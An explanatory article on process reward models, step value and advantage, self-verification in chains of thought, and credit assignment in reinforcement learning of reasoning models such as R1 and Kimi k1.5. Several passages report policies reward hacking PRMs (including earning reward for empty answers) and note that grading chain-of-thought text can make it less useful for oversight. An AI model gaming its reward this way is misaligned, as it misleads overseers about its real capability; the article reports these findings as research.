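# Process reward models and self-verification in the chain of thought as estimates of step value

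## What is a step-level value estimate, and where can one come from?

A language model usually writes out its reasoning on a hard problem before it gives an answer. Researchers call this reasoning the chain of thought and divide it into steps, each a line or a paragraph long. A step-level value estimate is a judgement of how good one of those steps is, rather than how good the final answer is. It can come from a process reward model (PRM), which is a separate model that scores the steps, or from the model writing the solution, which often checks its own work in sentences like "wait, that sign is wrong". This checking is called self-verification, or in-context verification.

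Self-verification needs no extra model and appears even when training rewards only the final answer. Whether it makes PRMs unnecessary depends on what a PRM estimates and what people want the estimate for. The terms for describing both come from reinforcement learning.

### Rewards that arrive only at the end

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, a grader returns a number called the reward, and an update to the model's weights makes high-reward attempts more probable. In mathematics the grader can be a short program, since it only has to compare the final answer with the known one. Zhang (2026) cites R1 as a leading case in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how such training distributes credit. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1 on mathematical problems with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct, and the model learned to produce long chains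 of thought. This kind of reward is outcome-only because it does not depend on the steps.

The policy is the language model being trained. Given any text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). A complete solution sampled from the policy is a rollout, and the question together with all the steps written so far is a prefix. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes generation as a decision process in which the prefix is the state and the next token is the action. The new state is the old one with the token appended, so the only randomness comes from the policy's choices. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses a coarser version in which a whole step counts as one action. In both versions, an outcome-only reward is zero for every action except the last.

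That is very little information per token. Zhang gives response lengths from about 500 tokens for a grade-school problem to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics, with R1 averaging about 23,000 on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition. A single number scores all the tokens in a response, and the credit assignment problem is to work out which tokens or steps contributed to it.

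### Step value, advantage and step correctness

The value of a step is the policy's chance of success once the step is on the page:

V(prefix) = P(correct final answer | prefix, policy)

The advantage of a step is the change in value that the step brings about:

A(step) = V(prefix including the step) − V(prefix before the step)

Setlur and colleagues call this quantity progress. Reinforcement learning textbooks define advantage more generally, as the expected return of an action minus the expected return of the state, but this reduces to the same subtraction when transitions are predictable and there is no reward before the end. The advantages along a rollout sum to the final reward minus the value of the bare question, because all the values in between cancel. Pang and Wang (2026) use this fact in one of their proofs in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*.

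Anyone with access to the policy can estimate V, even though the text itself doesn't show it. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) feeds the prefix back into the policy, samples several continuations and uses the fraction that reach the right answer as the estimate. Returning to an arbitrary midpoint in a text requires only a copy of the prefix, whereas most reinforcement learning environments don't allow it at all.

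Step correctness is different from step value. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of mathematical solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step, defines a step as wrong if it contains a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing condition, regardless of what the model does next. The experts marked only the first error because the correctness of later steps is ambiguous. If a solution has x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that a PRM should assess whether the current step is right, whereas a value model predicts whether the solution will come out right. The paper stresses this distinction because many PRMs learn from counts of successful continuations,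 which measure the chance of success.

The two properties often differ on hard problems, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the correct answer. Among solutions with a correct final answer, Zheng and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems (the GSM8K dataset) and 51.8% of those to Olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH). The solutions came from open Qwen and Llama models of 2024, so the percentages describe only those models.

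### An invented example

Suppose a model is solving a word problem that includes multiplying 12 by 15. In step 3 it writes 170, and in step 4 it corrects this to 180. Someone samples ten continuations from each prefix and counts the successes. All the numbers here are made up.

| Prefix ends with | Successes in 10 | Step value | Advantage of the latest step | Is the latest step correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
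| The question alone | 5 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Step 1 | 6 | 0.6 | +0.1 | Yes |
| Step 2 | 7 | 0.7 | +0.1 | Yes |
| Step 3, the arithmetic slip | 1 | 0.1 | −0.6 | No |
| Step 4, which catches the slip | 7 | 0.7 | +0.6 | Yes |

Steps 2 and 4 are both correct and both leave the solution with a value of 0.7, but their advantages are +0.1 and +0.6. Step 4 has by far the highest advantage in the table, although it only restores the value the solution had before the slip. The slip lowered the value by the same amount, so a policy credited with exact advantages would gain nothing by making mistakes in order to correct them.

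A correct step can also have an advantage of zero, for instance when it restates the question. This seems to be typical. When Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated advantages on part of MATH, a set of competition problems, most steps barely changed the chance of success.

The value of 0.1 after the slip already includes the chance that the policy will detect it. Since the policy succeeds 7 times in 10 once it has written the correction, it must write that correction at most about one time in seven, or the value after the slip would exceed 0.1. Step value therefore partly measures self-verification, and a policy that checks its work more reliably has higher values after its own errors.

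The same step, with the same multiplication error, can have a different advantage under a stronger policy. If that policy also succeeds 7 times in 10 before the error but 6 times in 10 after it, the advantage of step 3 is now −0.1. The text is the same and the policies differ only in their ability to recover from the error, so step value is defined only relative to a policy.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. One model wrote the opening of a solution to each problem, another inserted an error, and seven models then continued the same flawed text. On GSM8K, the small Command R7B reached the right answer in 8.8% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B in 46.4% and R1 in 87.0%. Without the error, all three had scored between 88% and 97%. These figures are averages over many problems with one completion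 each, whereas the invented example uses ten continuations of a single prefix.

Recovery from errors also depends on who wrote the preceding text and on the task, not only on the model's strength. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, recovered in 24.0% of cases when the error was in the shared text and in 66.4% when it was in an opening the model had written itself. Silver and colleagues suspect that an unfamiliar style keeps the model from starting its usual self-checking. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), the smallest of the distilled R1 models did 1.3 times as well as the largest after a short irrelevant passage in the chain of thought. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that models trained for long reasoning recover from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-following models on tasks that benefit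 from step-by-step computation, but less often than those models on LogiQA2, which the study classes as pattern matching.

### How many continuations does an estimate need?

Ten continuations give only a rough estimate. The standard error on the difference between two values in the table is about 0.2, so the slip clearly lowered the value, but the +0.1 for step 2 could easily be noise. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns against treating such a fraction as the probability itself, since repeating the sampling could give a different count and a PRM trained on the fraction may fit the noise.

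*ForkGRPO* (2026) reports how often estimates from a few continuations agreed with a 32-continuation reference on whether the value had risen or fallen. It studies diffusion language models, which do not write strictly from left to right. On GSM8K, the agreement was 74.4% with two continuations, 92.3% with eight and 94.8% with sixteen. The small samples seem to have been drawn from the same 32, which would inflate the agreement somewhat. Even so, eight continuations look like enough to get the direction of most changes right on easy problems.

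Large drops in value occur in real solutions. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed attempts by the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B at AIME 2026 problems, cut each at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from every cut. In the attempts it plots, continuations from the early cuts often reached the right answer, which means much of the text in those failed solutions was usable. At later cuts, the success rate fell sharply and stayed low.

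### Three uses of the estimate

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the uses of step scores into training and test-time computation, and it divides test-time computation into re-ranking complete candidates and guided search. These three uses place different requirements on the scores.

Credit assignment in training requires estimating which steps within a single solution raised the chance of success and which lowered it. These estimates must also stay reliable as the policy changes in response to them.

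Choosing among finished solutions is less demanding. In Best-of-N, a system samples N solutions to one question and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so overrating every solution by the same amount does no harm. Because the solutions already have final answers, a scorer may do well by scoring only the answers.

Guiding a solution while it is being written requires judging it before it reaches an answer. Beam search, the standard method, keeps a few prefixes, samples several next steps from each, scores the results and continues from the best. Setlur and colleagues show that ranking steps by value can give the opposite order to ranking them by advantage. In their example, a step from a promising prefix lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and a step from a weaker prefix raises it by 0.20. A search that ranks by value alone keeps the harmful step, because its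 prefix was already strong, and discards the helpful one.

### A score can be a reward, and a written check is an action

The scores of a PRM can enter the training update directly. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training method GRPO, describes one way to do this. The PRM scores every step of every sampled solution, the procedure rescales the scores to a common mean and spread, and each token's credit is the sum of the rescaled scores from its own step to the end. In the invented example, a low score for step 3 would reduce the credit of the tokens in steps 1, 2 and 3, but not step 4. The text of the solution does not change, so the slip remains and the value of the prefix is still 0.1 unless another procedure discards the step and samples a new one.

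A check inside the chain of thought, by contrast, consists of tokens that the policy chose, so in the decision process it is a series of actions. Everything the model writes after the correction in step 4 depends on it, and the chance of success rises from 0.1 to 0.7. The reward for step 4 is still zero, as it is for every step before the end, so the correction affects the training update only through the final answer it helps to produce.

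A check written in the chain of thought steers the solution more directly than a process reward model's score, because it changes the solution without a search procedure. But it provides no number for credit assignment unless a separate method extracts one from the text and feeds it back as a reward.

### Critics, GRPO and uniform credit

The older remedy for sparse rewards is a critic, a network trained alongside the policy to predict step value at every token. PPO, long the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, relies on one. A critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* adds that when only the last token is rewarded, it may be hard to train a critic that is accurate at earlier tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested critics on GSM8K and MATH with policies of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, and found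 the critics barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. These models are small by present standards, and the result may not hold for larger ones.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does not use a critic. It samples a group of rollouts for the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token of the rollout. If 5 of 10 rollouts in the invented example are correct, each token of a correct rollout gets +1 and each token of a wrong one gets −1. So when a rollout makes the slip, corrects it and reaches the right answer, GRPO reinforces "170" as strongly as the correction. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that GRPO assigns credit between rollouts but not within them. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning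 Diverges* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which the sound steps before an error get the same penalty as everything after it.

GRPO can still learn which steps are good. Only one in ten rollouts that contain the slip succeeds, so the average credit for writing "170" is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. Pang and Wang prove more generally that, with large groups, the expected GRPO update approximates the update that true step advantages would give, up to a scaling factor that depends on how hard the question is. But this holds on average, and real groups are small. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 solutions per question, and a prefix thousands of tokens long will hardly ever occur twice among them. Zhang calls uniform credit "a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories", and *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) still lists uniform credit as a key limitation of GRPO.

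Setlur and colleagues show that adding the policy's own step advantages to the outcome reward gives a policy gradient equivalent to the one from the outcome reward alone. Accurate estimates of the policy's own step values therefore mainly reduce noise, though this can still speed up training considerably. Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with sampled continuations and matched the best accuracy of their baselines in as little as a third of the time. To push the policy somewhere that the outcome reward would not, the step scores must carry information from another source, such as another policy's chances of success or a person's view of whether the step is valid. Setlur and colleagues recommend using another policy, but not one that is too capable, because a policy that can finish the problem from any prefix gives both good and bad steps an advantage near zero.

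PRMs and self-verification could both help address the lack of step-level credit under uniform credit assignment. A PRM can give step 3 a low score even in a rollout that ends well, and Zheng and colleagues, in their survey of process reward models, expect this denser feedback to make credit assignment more stable and learning faster. They also cite work on Self-PRM as evidence that language models develop a PRM-like ability to judge themselves under reinforcement learning, without step labels. If so, a policy that catches its mistakes will fail less often after a sound prefix, and fewer good steps will be penalized for a bad ending. However, the checks are still subject to uniform credit. After the correction in step 4, the invented policy still fails 3 times in 10, and in each of those rollouts GRPO assigns −1 to the correction, even though it raised the chance of success by 0.6.

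## How is a process reward model trained, and what does its score measure?

A PRM usually starts out as an ordinary language model. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, took a model already trained on mathematics, removed the layer that predicts the next token and replaced it with a small network that outputs a number r at the end of each step. Training pushes r towards a label y, which is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, by minimizing the cross-entropy loss:

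loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], summed over the steps

On average, this loss is lowest when r equals the probability that a step like this one has the label 1, so what the score measures depends on where the labels come from. If people label every valid step 1, r estimates step correctness. It estimates something closer to step value if a program labels a step 1 whenever some policy continuing from it succeeds. Researchers call both kinds of model a PRM.

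### Labels from people

Uesato and colleagues, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), asked people to find the first significant error in each solution. *AutoPRM* (2024), which reuses the procedure, defines an error as significant if the reasoning is incorrect, or if nobody could now reach the correct solution without revising that step. Steps before the error get the label "correct" and later ones "incorrect". Because the second condition depends on whether the correct solution is still reachable, even these labels did not measure correctness alone.

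The resulting PRM did about as well on the grade-school problems of GSM8K as an outcome reward model (ORM), which gives one score to a complete solution. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the solutions were too short for step labels to add much.

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had annotators mark about 800,000 steps as good, neutral or bad, in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition mathematics problems. OpenAI released the labels as PRM800K, which is still a standard training set. The team also used active learning, which means choosing the most informative examples to label. They chose solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. In the main test, a model generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Picking the solution with the highest PRM score gave the right answer to 78.2%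 of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an ORM and 69.6% for majority voting, which takes the most common answer. This result strengthened the case for step labels, though it only tested them for choosing among finished solutions.

Human labels are expensive, so researchers have also tried to estimate the same quantity with cheaper methods. Zhang and colleagues had a large language model judge every step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites recent work by Kamoi and colleagues, who trained step verifiers with formal verification tools instead of human annotation.

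### Labels from sampled continuations

Wang and colleagues avoided step annotation by redefining a good step as one with the potential to lead to the right answer. A second model, the completer, writes N endings from the prefix that ends with that step, and a program compares their answers with the known one. The step's soft label is the fraction of endings that are right. Its hard label is 1 if at least one ending is right and 0 otherwise.

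The soft label is the sampled estimate of step value, with the completer as the policy. The hard label measures something else. If the completer succeeds with probability V from a prefix, then

P(hard label = 1) = 1 − (1 − V)^N

Some invented cases show how far this can be from correctness.

| Step | Value V under the completer | Chance of a "good" label, N = 4 | Chance of a "good" label, N = 8 |
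|---|---|---|---|
| Valid step, easy problem | 0.70 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Arithmetic slip, sometimes repaired | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Valid step, very hard problem | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

With eight continuations, the slip gets a "good" label more than half the time, while the valid step on the hard problem gets a "bad" label two-thirds of the time. More continuations make a "good" label more likely for both valid steps and slips.

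Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer matched the human marks 86% of the time with four continuations, and less often with more, which they attribute to false positives. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human marks as the number of continuations grew. The labels were also worse when the completer had not trained on the questions in the sample. A completer's training can affect its chance of finishing a problem, but not whether a given step is valid.

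The labels were still useful. When DeepSeek 67B generated 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, selecting an answer by the PRM's score gave 47.0% accuracy, compared with 45.4% for majority voting and 45.3% for an ORM. Using the PRM as a reward in PPO raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while using an ORM raised it to 31.3%.

After that training, however, the PRM was worse than majority voting at choosing among the improved policy's MATH solutions (41.1% against 42.3%). Wang and colleagues think the PRM was no longer strong enough for the policy. Its labels may also have contributed, because they were made before the policy changed and recorded how often a different 7-billion-parameter model succeeded.

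### When a wrong step leads to a right answer

Zhang and colleagues followed the Math-Shepherd recipe on about 500,000 problems, with eight continuations per step. In Best-of-8, the resulting PRMs did no better on average than majority voting. They were also much worse at locating errors than a PRM trained on the smaller PRM800K dataset. Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to the labels, since a completer can reach the right answer after an incorrect step or a wrong answer after a correct one.

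To test this, the team labelled the same 860,000 solutions by continuations and by a language model acting as judge, and compared the resulting PRMs with one trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples. On ProcessBench, the average score was 40.1 for continuations, 46.5 for the judge and 56.5 for human labels. In Best-of-8 the order reversed, with 65.9% for continuations, 65.3% for the judge and 64.9% for human labels. These differences are small, but a reversal makes sense because Best-of-N measures whether the chosen answer is right, and a PRM that penalises flawed steps will mark down some solutions that reach the right answer.

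The label noise hurts PRMs most on such solutions. ProcessBench contains 259 of them for Omni-MATH, its hardest problem set. A PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd labels found the error in 1.2% of them, while the same base model trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2%.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the noise with consensus filtering, keeping a solution only if the continuations and the judge indicated the same first wrong step. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it located errors roughly as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Hard and soft labels had performed similarly on the noisy data, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering. A soft label of 0.6 on a valid step trains the PRM to treat the step as partly wrong. The researchers also tried requiring more than one successful continuation before calling a step correct, and performance fell as they raised the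 requirement.

The PRMs from this work beat majority voting in Best-of-8. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 67.6%, against 66.2% for voting. The 72-billion-parameter version reached 69.3%, but an ORM of the same size reached 68.9%, so the step scores added little when choosing among finished solutions.

All of this is noise only if the score is meant to measure correctness. If a completer recovers from a mistaken step in one continuation out of ten, that rate accurately reflects the step's value for that completer, which may be what a search procedure needs. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) argues that in guided decoding, a model trained to verify complete solutions can fail to account for what an unfinished one is likely to lead to. A correctness score does not show whether a valid step leads to a dead end.

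Outside mathematics, correctness labels are harder to obtain. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that for agents, models that act over many steps, it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so this has to be inferred from eventual outcomes. *PRO-Step* (2026), which studies systems that search documents as they reason, says that PRM research still concentrates on formal reasoning. In these systems, a step must be both logically valid and supported by the retrieved passages. *PRO-Step* trains a generative PRM, which writes out its reasoning before scoring, to check both.

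### Labels from another policy's progress

Setlur and colleagues measure a step's progress using a separate policy, the prover. The policy being trained writes the step. The prover then continues from the prefix with and without the step, and the label is its success rate with the step minus its success rate without it.

Suppose a step sets up the equation needed to solve a word problem, and a prover succeeds 4 times in 10 without the step and 8 times in 10 with it. The step's label is then +0.4. The label would be 0 for a prover that always fails or always succeeds, with or without the step. Because the label measures how much the step helps a particular prover, it can be positive even when the step doesn't help the policy itself.

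Progress labels are noisier than value labels from the same number of samples, because each one is the difference between two estimates. They can also be negative, so the PRM has to predict a signed number rather than the probability of a label.

### Step scores from outcome labels alone

Sampling eight continuations per step for a ten-step solution requires 80 extra completions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, estimate that collecting step labels this way takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM. Their alternative, the implicit PRM, is trained using only labels for whole solutions.

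It needs two language models, a fixed reference model and a second model that training changes. The score of a complete solution is the scaled log-ratio of the probabilities that the two models give it:

r(solution) = β log [π(solution) / π_ref(solution)]

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the reference model and β is a positive constant. Training treats r as an ordinary ORM score, raising it for solutions with a correct answer and lowering it for the rest. This makes the trained model assign more probability than the reference model does to text that tends to occur in correct solutions.

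A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Adding up only the tokens of one step gives that step's score:

score(step) = β × Σ over tokens in the step of log [π(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far)]

If the trained model assigns a step twice the probability that the reference model does, the score is β log 2, or about 0.035 with the paper's β of 0.05. If it assigns half the probability, the score is about −0.035.

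The step scores have a connection to value. Let q be the sum of the scores up to some point in the solution. Yuan and colleagues prove that

q(prefix) = β log E[exp(r(solution) / β)]

where the expectation E is over continuations sampled from the reference model. The reason is short. For any continuation, the ratio π/π_ref of the whole solution equals the ratio for the prefix times the ratio for the continuation. Averaged over the reference model's continuations, the second ratio is the sum of π_ref × π/π_ref, which is the sum of π, which is 1. Only the ratio for the prefix remains.

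So q is a kind of average of the scores that the reference model's continuations would get, and a step's score is the change in q, which makes it a form of advantage. q approaches the mean of the continuations' scores when β is very large, as in a soft label, and their maximum when β is near zero, as in a hard label. If half the continuations scored 1 and half scored 0, q would be 0.62 with β = 1 and 0.97 with β = 0.05. A small β therefore gives an optimistic estimate when scores range from 0 to 1.

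A soft label, the fraction of continuations that succeed, is an unbiased estimate of the sampling policy's own step value, and it is too low only by the standard of a better policy. Yuan and colleagues are therefore unconvincing when they argue that q may be more accurate than hard or soft labels because hard labels overestimate value, soft labels underestimate it and q lies between them. The identity also holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, so it guarantees that the step scores agree with the solution's score, but not that the solution's score is right.

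In experiments, implicit PRMs trained on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each were better than the team's own reimplementation of Math-Shepherd at picking the best of several solutions to MATH problems. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training brought no further gain. Training made the model's probabilities useful for ranking solutions, but mostly did not make the model better at solving problems.

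### Labels from a model's own probabilities

Training the implicit PRM still requires knowing which final answers are correct. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement too. They start from unlabeled solutions and examine where a general language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, would place the first error.

For each candidate position, they write a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the candidate step, and read off the probabilities that the model gives these marks. The score of position j is

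S(j) = log P(minus after step j) + Σ over earlier steps of log P(plus)

A solution without errors has a plus sign after every step. The method places about 13 solutions in one context and scores their marks jointly, so the solutions already marked serve as examples for the next. However, the joint score can become very high when every solution has the same pattern of marks, such as an error in the first step, regardless of what the solutions contain. The method therefore adds a penalty when more than about three quarters of a batch falls into such patterns.

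Reinforcement learning then trains a PRM, built on the same language model, to predict error positions that have a high joint score. The finished PRM scores one solution at a time. Its score estimates correctness as the original model would judge it when shown several examples, so the PRM will also learn any error that the original model makes consistently.

On ProcessBench, the unsupervised PRM scored between 8 and 14 points higher than the same language model judging each solution separately, though the best supervised PRMs may locate errors better, according to the paper. In Best-of-8 with a Qwen policy, the unsupervised PRM averaged 60.1% over three benchmarks. A PRM trained on the human labels for the same solutions averaged 60.0%, two implicit PRMs 60.0% and 60.1%, and the best PRM in the comparison 60.8%. Perfect selection would have given 69.1%. Because Best-of-8 barely separates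 these PRMs, matching supervised PRMs on it is limited evidence that the unsupervised PRM is as good.

The gains over majority voting were largest for weak policies, and voting was hard to beat with larger models. A search guided by the PRM, using up to 256 solutions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, was 6.9 points more accurate than voting.

Gadetsky and colleagues also used the PRM as the only reward in reinforcement learning, with a rule that gives each solution roughly the score of its lowest-scoring step. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached an average of 47.3% on the three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% when it was rewarded for correct final answers. Both Qwen2.5-Math models completed training with no sign of reward hacking, whereas the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed within 50 iterations when trained with the human-labelled PRM.

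The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B hacked both rewards, after about 100 iterations with the unsupervised PRM and 30 with the human-labelled one. To find out why, the team trained another PRM by supervised learning on labels that the unsupervised PRM had generated. With this new PRM, the policy stopped earning reward for empty answers, which the human-labelled PRM had rewarded, but it still hacked the score in another way. The labels therefore seem to affect how a policy exploits a PRM more than the training procedure does.

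### From step scores to one number

To rank finished solutions, a system must turn each solution's step scores into a single number. Common choices are the last score, the minimum, the product or the sum. The appropriate choice depends on what the scores estimate.

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were, the product is the probability that the whole solution is free of errors. The minimum is a rougher measure that uses only the lowest step score. The product penalizes length. At 0.95 per step, a ten-step solution scores 0.60 and a twenty-step one 0.36. The sum favours solutions with many steps, and a policy can exploit this in training.

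Multiplying value scores counts the same evidence several times, because the value after step 4 already takes account of steps 1 to 3. Suppose a PRM estimates value, the question has a value of 0.5 before any steps are written, and two finished solutions have the following invented scores.

| Solution | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with a slip and its correction | 0.6, 0.7, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.03 | +0.2 |
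| B, without a slip | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.13 | +0.1 |

The PRM's final estimate is higher for A, but the minimum and the product of its step estimates are higher for B, because A's error lowers both even though A later corrects it. This is a problem for policies that check their own work, since their solutions contain many errors that they later correct. Scoring solutions by the minimum of a correctness PRM's step scores causes the same problem.

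The sum of the changes in value ranks solutions to the same question in the same order as the last value does, because the sum is the last value minus the value of the question, which is the same for every solution. For the implicit PRM, the sum of the step scores is the score of the whole solution. Yuan and colleagues instead used the lowest step score, which ranks a solution by its most damaging step.

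Zhang and colleagues tested rules for turning step scores into a solution score on PRMs trained with different labels. Taking the last score worked significantly better than taking the minimum or the product for PRMs trained on continuation labels, but worse than either for PRMs trained on labels from people or a judge. The team uses the product for its own PRMs. Wang and colleagues used the minimum with continuation labels, so a different rule might have improved the Math-Shepherd results.

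The unsupervised PRM looks like an exception. It estimates where the first error is, but the last step's score did about as well as the product of all the step scores, with average differences of one point or less across four policies. This is likely because its instructions tell the model to treat every step after an error as wrong too, so the last score, like the product, depends on whether there has been an error anywhere.

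The drawback of using a value PRM's score at the last step is that the PRM then functions as an ORM, because the solution is complete and the score is a judgement of the final answer. Some PRMs behave this way even under the minimum rule. For four of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, including Math-Shepherd's PRM and Skywork-PRM-7B, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions.

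## Why did large-scale reasoning training leave process reward models out?

By January 2025, PRMs had proved useful for choosing among finished solutions and brought modest gains as training rewards for small models. That month, two Chinese companies described large reasoning models whose training relied on the final answer. DeepSeek had tried PRMs while developing R1 but abandoned them, and Moonshot AI trained Kimi k1.5 without even a critic. Their reasons differ, and later evidence supports some of them better than others.

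### DeepSeek's three objections

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) has a short section on unsuccessful attempts, which begins with PRMs.

The team's first objection is that a fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning. A solution to a grade-school math problem divides naturally into lines, but R1 generated an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of problems from 2024 competitions, and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Much of that text consists of checks, abandoned attempts and fresh starts. A sentence like "let me try some small cases" is neither correct nor incorrect. This is a serious problem for correctness labels, but it matters less for step value, which is defined at every point in the text, so the step boundaries can be arbitrary.

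The second difficulty is labelling the steps. The team says that models may annotate steps poorly and that people cannot annotate enough of them. In comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, PRMs trained on automatic labels located errors less well than one trained on human labels, which supports the first claim. Sampling continuations does measure step value, but it takes a lot of compute when solutions are long. Suppose a solution of R1's average length has ten equal steps, and eight continuations are sampled after each one. If every continuation is as long as the text it replaces, labelling the solution takes about 317,000 tokens, enough to write 36 more complete solutions.

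The third objection is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without solving more problems. The DeepSeek team says that a learned PRM inevitably leads to hacking, and that retraining the PRM takes extra computation and complicates the process. "Inevitably" seems too strong, since two of the three models that Gadetsky and colleagues trained with their unsupervised PRM showed no hacking. Still, R1's developers had stronger graders than a PRM. They found that fixed rules resisted hacking, and so did a language model that compared the final answer with a known one.

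The passage on PRMs mentions "our experiments" but gives no figures from them. It does not describe the PRM or its labels, and no table or chart in the supplement compares training with and without one. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the PRM failed badly or helped too little to justify the resources it used. The team warns that its failures do not show that these methods cannot produce good reasoning models.

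This negative result also applies only to training. The team found PRMs good at re-ranking solutions and guiding a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefit did not justify the extra computation. It reached a similar conclusion about Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many partial solutions and uses a value model to decide which to extend. Search with a pre-trained value model can improve answers at test time, but repeatedly training the policy and the value model on the results of their own searches did not work well, partly because there are so many possible continuations and partly because an accurate fine-grained value model is hard to train.

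Another reason not to grade the chain of thought is that people can oversee the model by reading its reasoning for signs of mistakes or bad intentions. If training rewards the text itself, the model may learn to write whatever the grader scores highly, and the text may become less informative.

### Would step values discourage exploration?

Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, dropped the critic partly to save computation. They also suspect that step values are unsuited to teaching long reasoning. In their example, a model can continue a partial solution with a step that leads straight to the answer or with one that contains an error. Even a perfect value function would rate the second step lower, so training would discourage it. But if the model later corrects the error and reaches the right answer, the attempt is a useful example of trial and error, and a reward for the final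 answer reinforces the whole attempt.

Du and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. How much it matters depends on what the step score measures. A true step value already includes the chance of recovery, so the slip in the invented multiplication example lowers the value by 0.6 for a weak policy but by only 0.1 for a stronger one. The penalty for errors shrinks as the policy gets better at catching them. A correctness label does not change in this way, because the slip is wrong however reliably the policy repairs it. A PRM trained on an older policy's success rates would also penalize the slip too heavily, subtracting 0.6 when the current policy's value falls by only 0.1.

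Training without a critic also penalizes the slip. Suppose the stronger policy solves the problem in half of its rollouts, so GRPO gives each success a credit of +1 and each failure −1. Suppose also that the policy succeeds 7 times in 10 from just before the slip and 6 times in 10 from just after it. The slip's average credit is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2, below the +0.4 average for all the steps the policy might write at that point. Over many samples, the slip therefore becomes less probable, just as it would with exact values.

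The argument is stronger as a hypothesis about learning over many updates, which an example with two candidate steps cannot settle. Step value describes the current policy, and a kind of attempt that usually fails today may be what the policy needs to train on to succeed later. Exact values give no credit for that later benefit. GRPO doesn't either, on average, but with a small group of rollouts, one lucky recovery can raise the probability of every step in that rollout, including the mistake. This noise might preserve more varied attempts early in training.

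Overall, the argument from exploration is stronger against a PRM that scores correctness than against the critic that Moonshot AI actually dropped.

### How well does a trained critic judge steps?

A more practical problem with critics is that their estimates can be poor. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured this while training the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model on MATH with PPO. They sampled 256 continuations from each prefix and treated the success rate, which had a standard error of at most about 0.03, as the true value. They then compared this value with the critic's estimate and with an estimate from a few fresh continuations, nine by default.

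The critic's estimate was within 0.05 of the true value for at most 65% of prefixes, and for fewer early in training. Estimates from small samples of nine continuations were that close for 70% to 90% of prefixes throughout training. This second figure makes the small samples look somewhat more accurate than they are. Nine continuations can only give multiples of one ninth, so when the true value is 0.5, the closest possible estimates are 0.44 and 0.56, and both count as misses. The high score must come largely from prefixes whose continuations nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

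In the more informative ranking test, the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether each method gave its highest estimate to the best one. For most of training, the critic did little better than the 20% expected from guessing, whereas the estimates from sampled continuations were usually highest for the best step.

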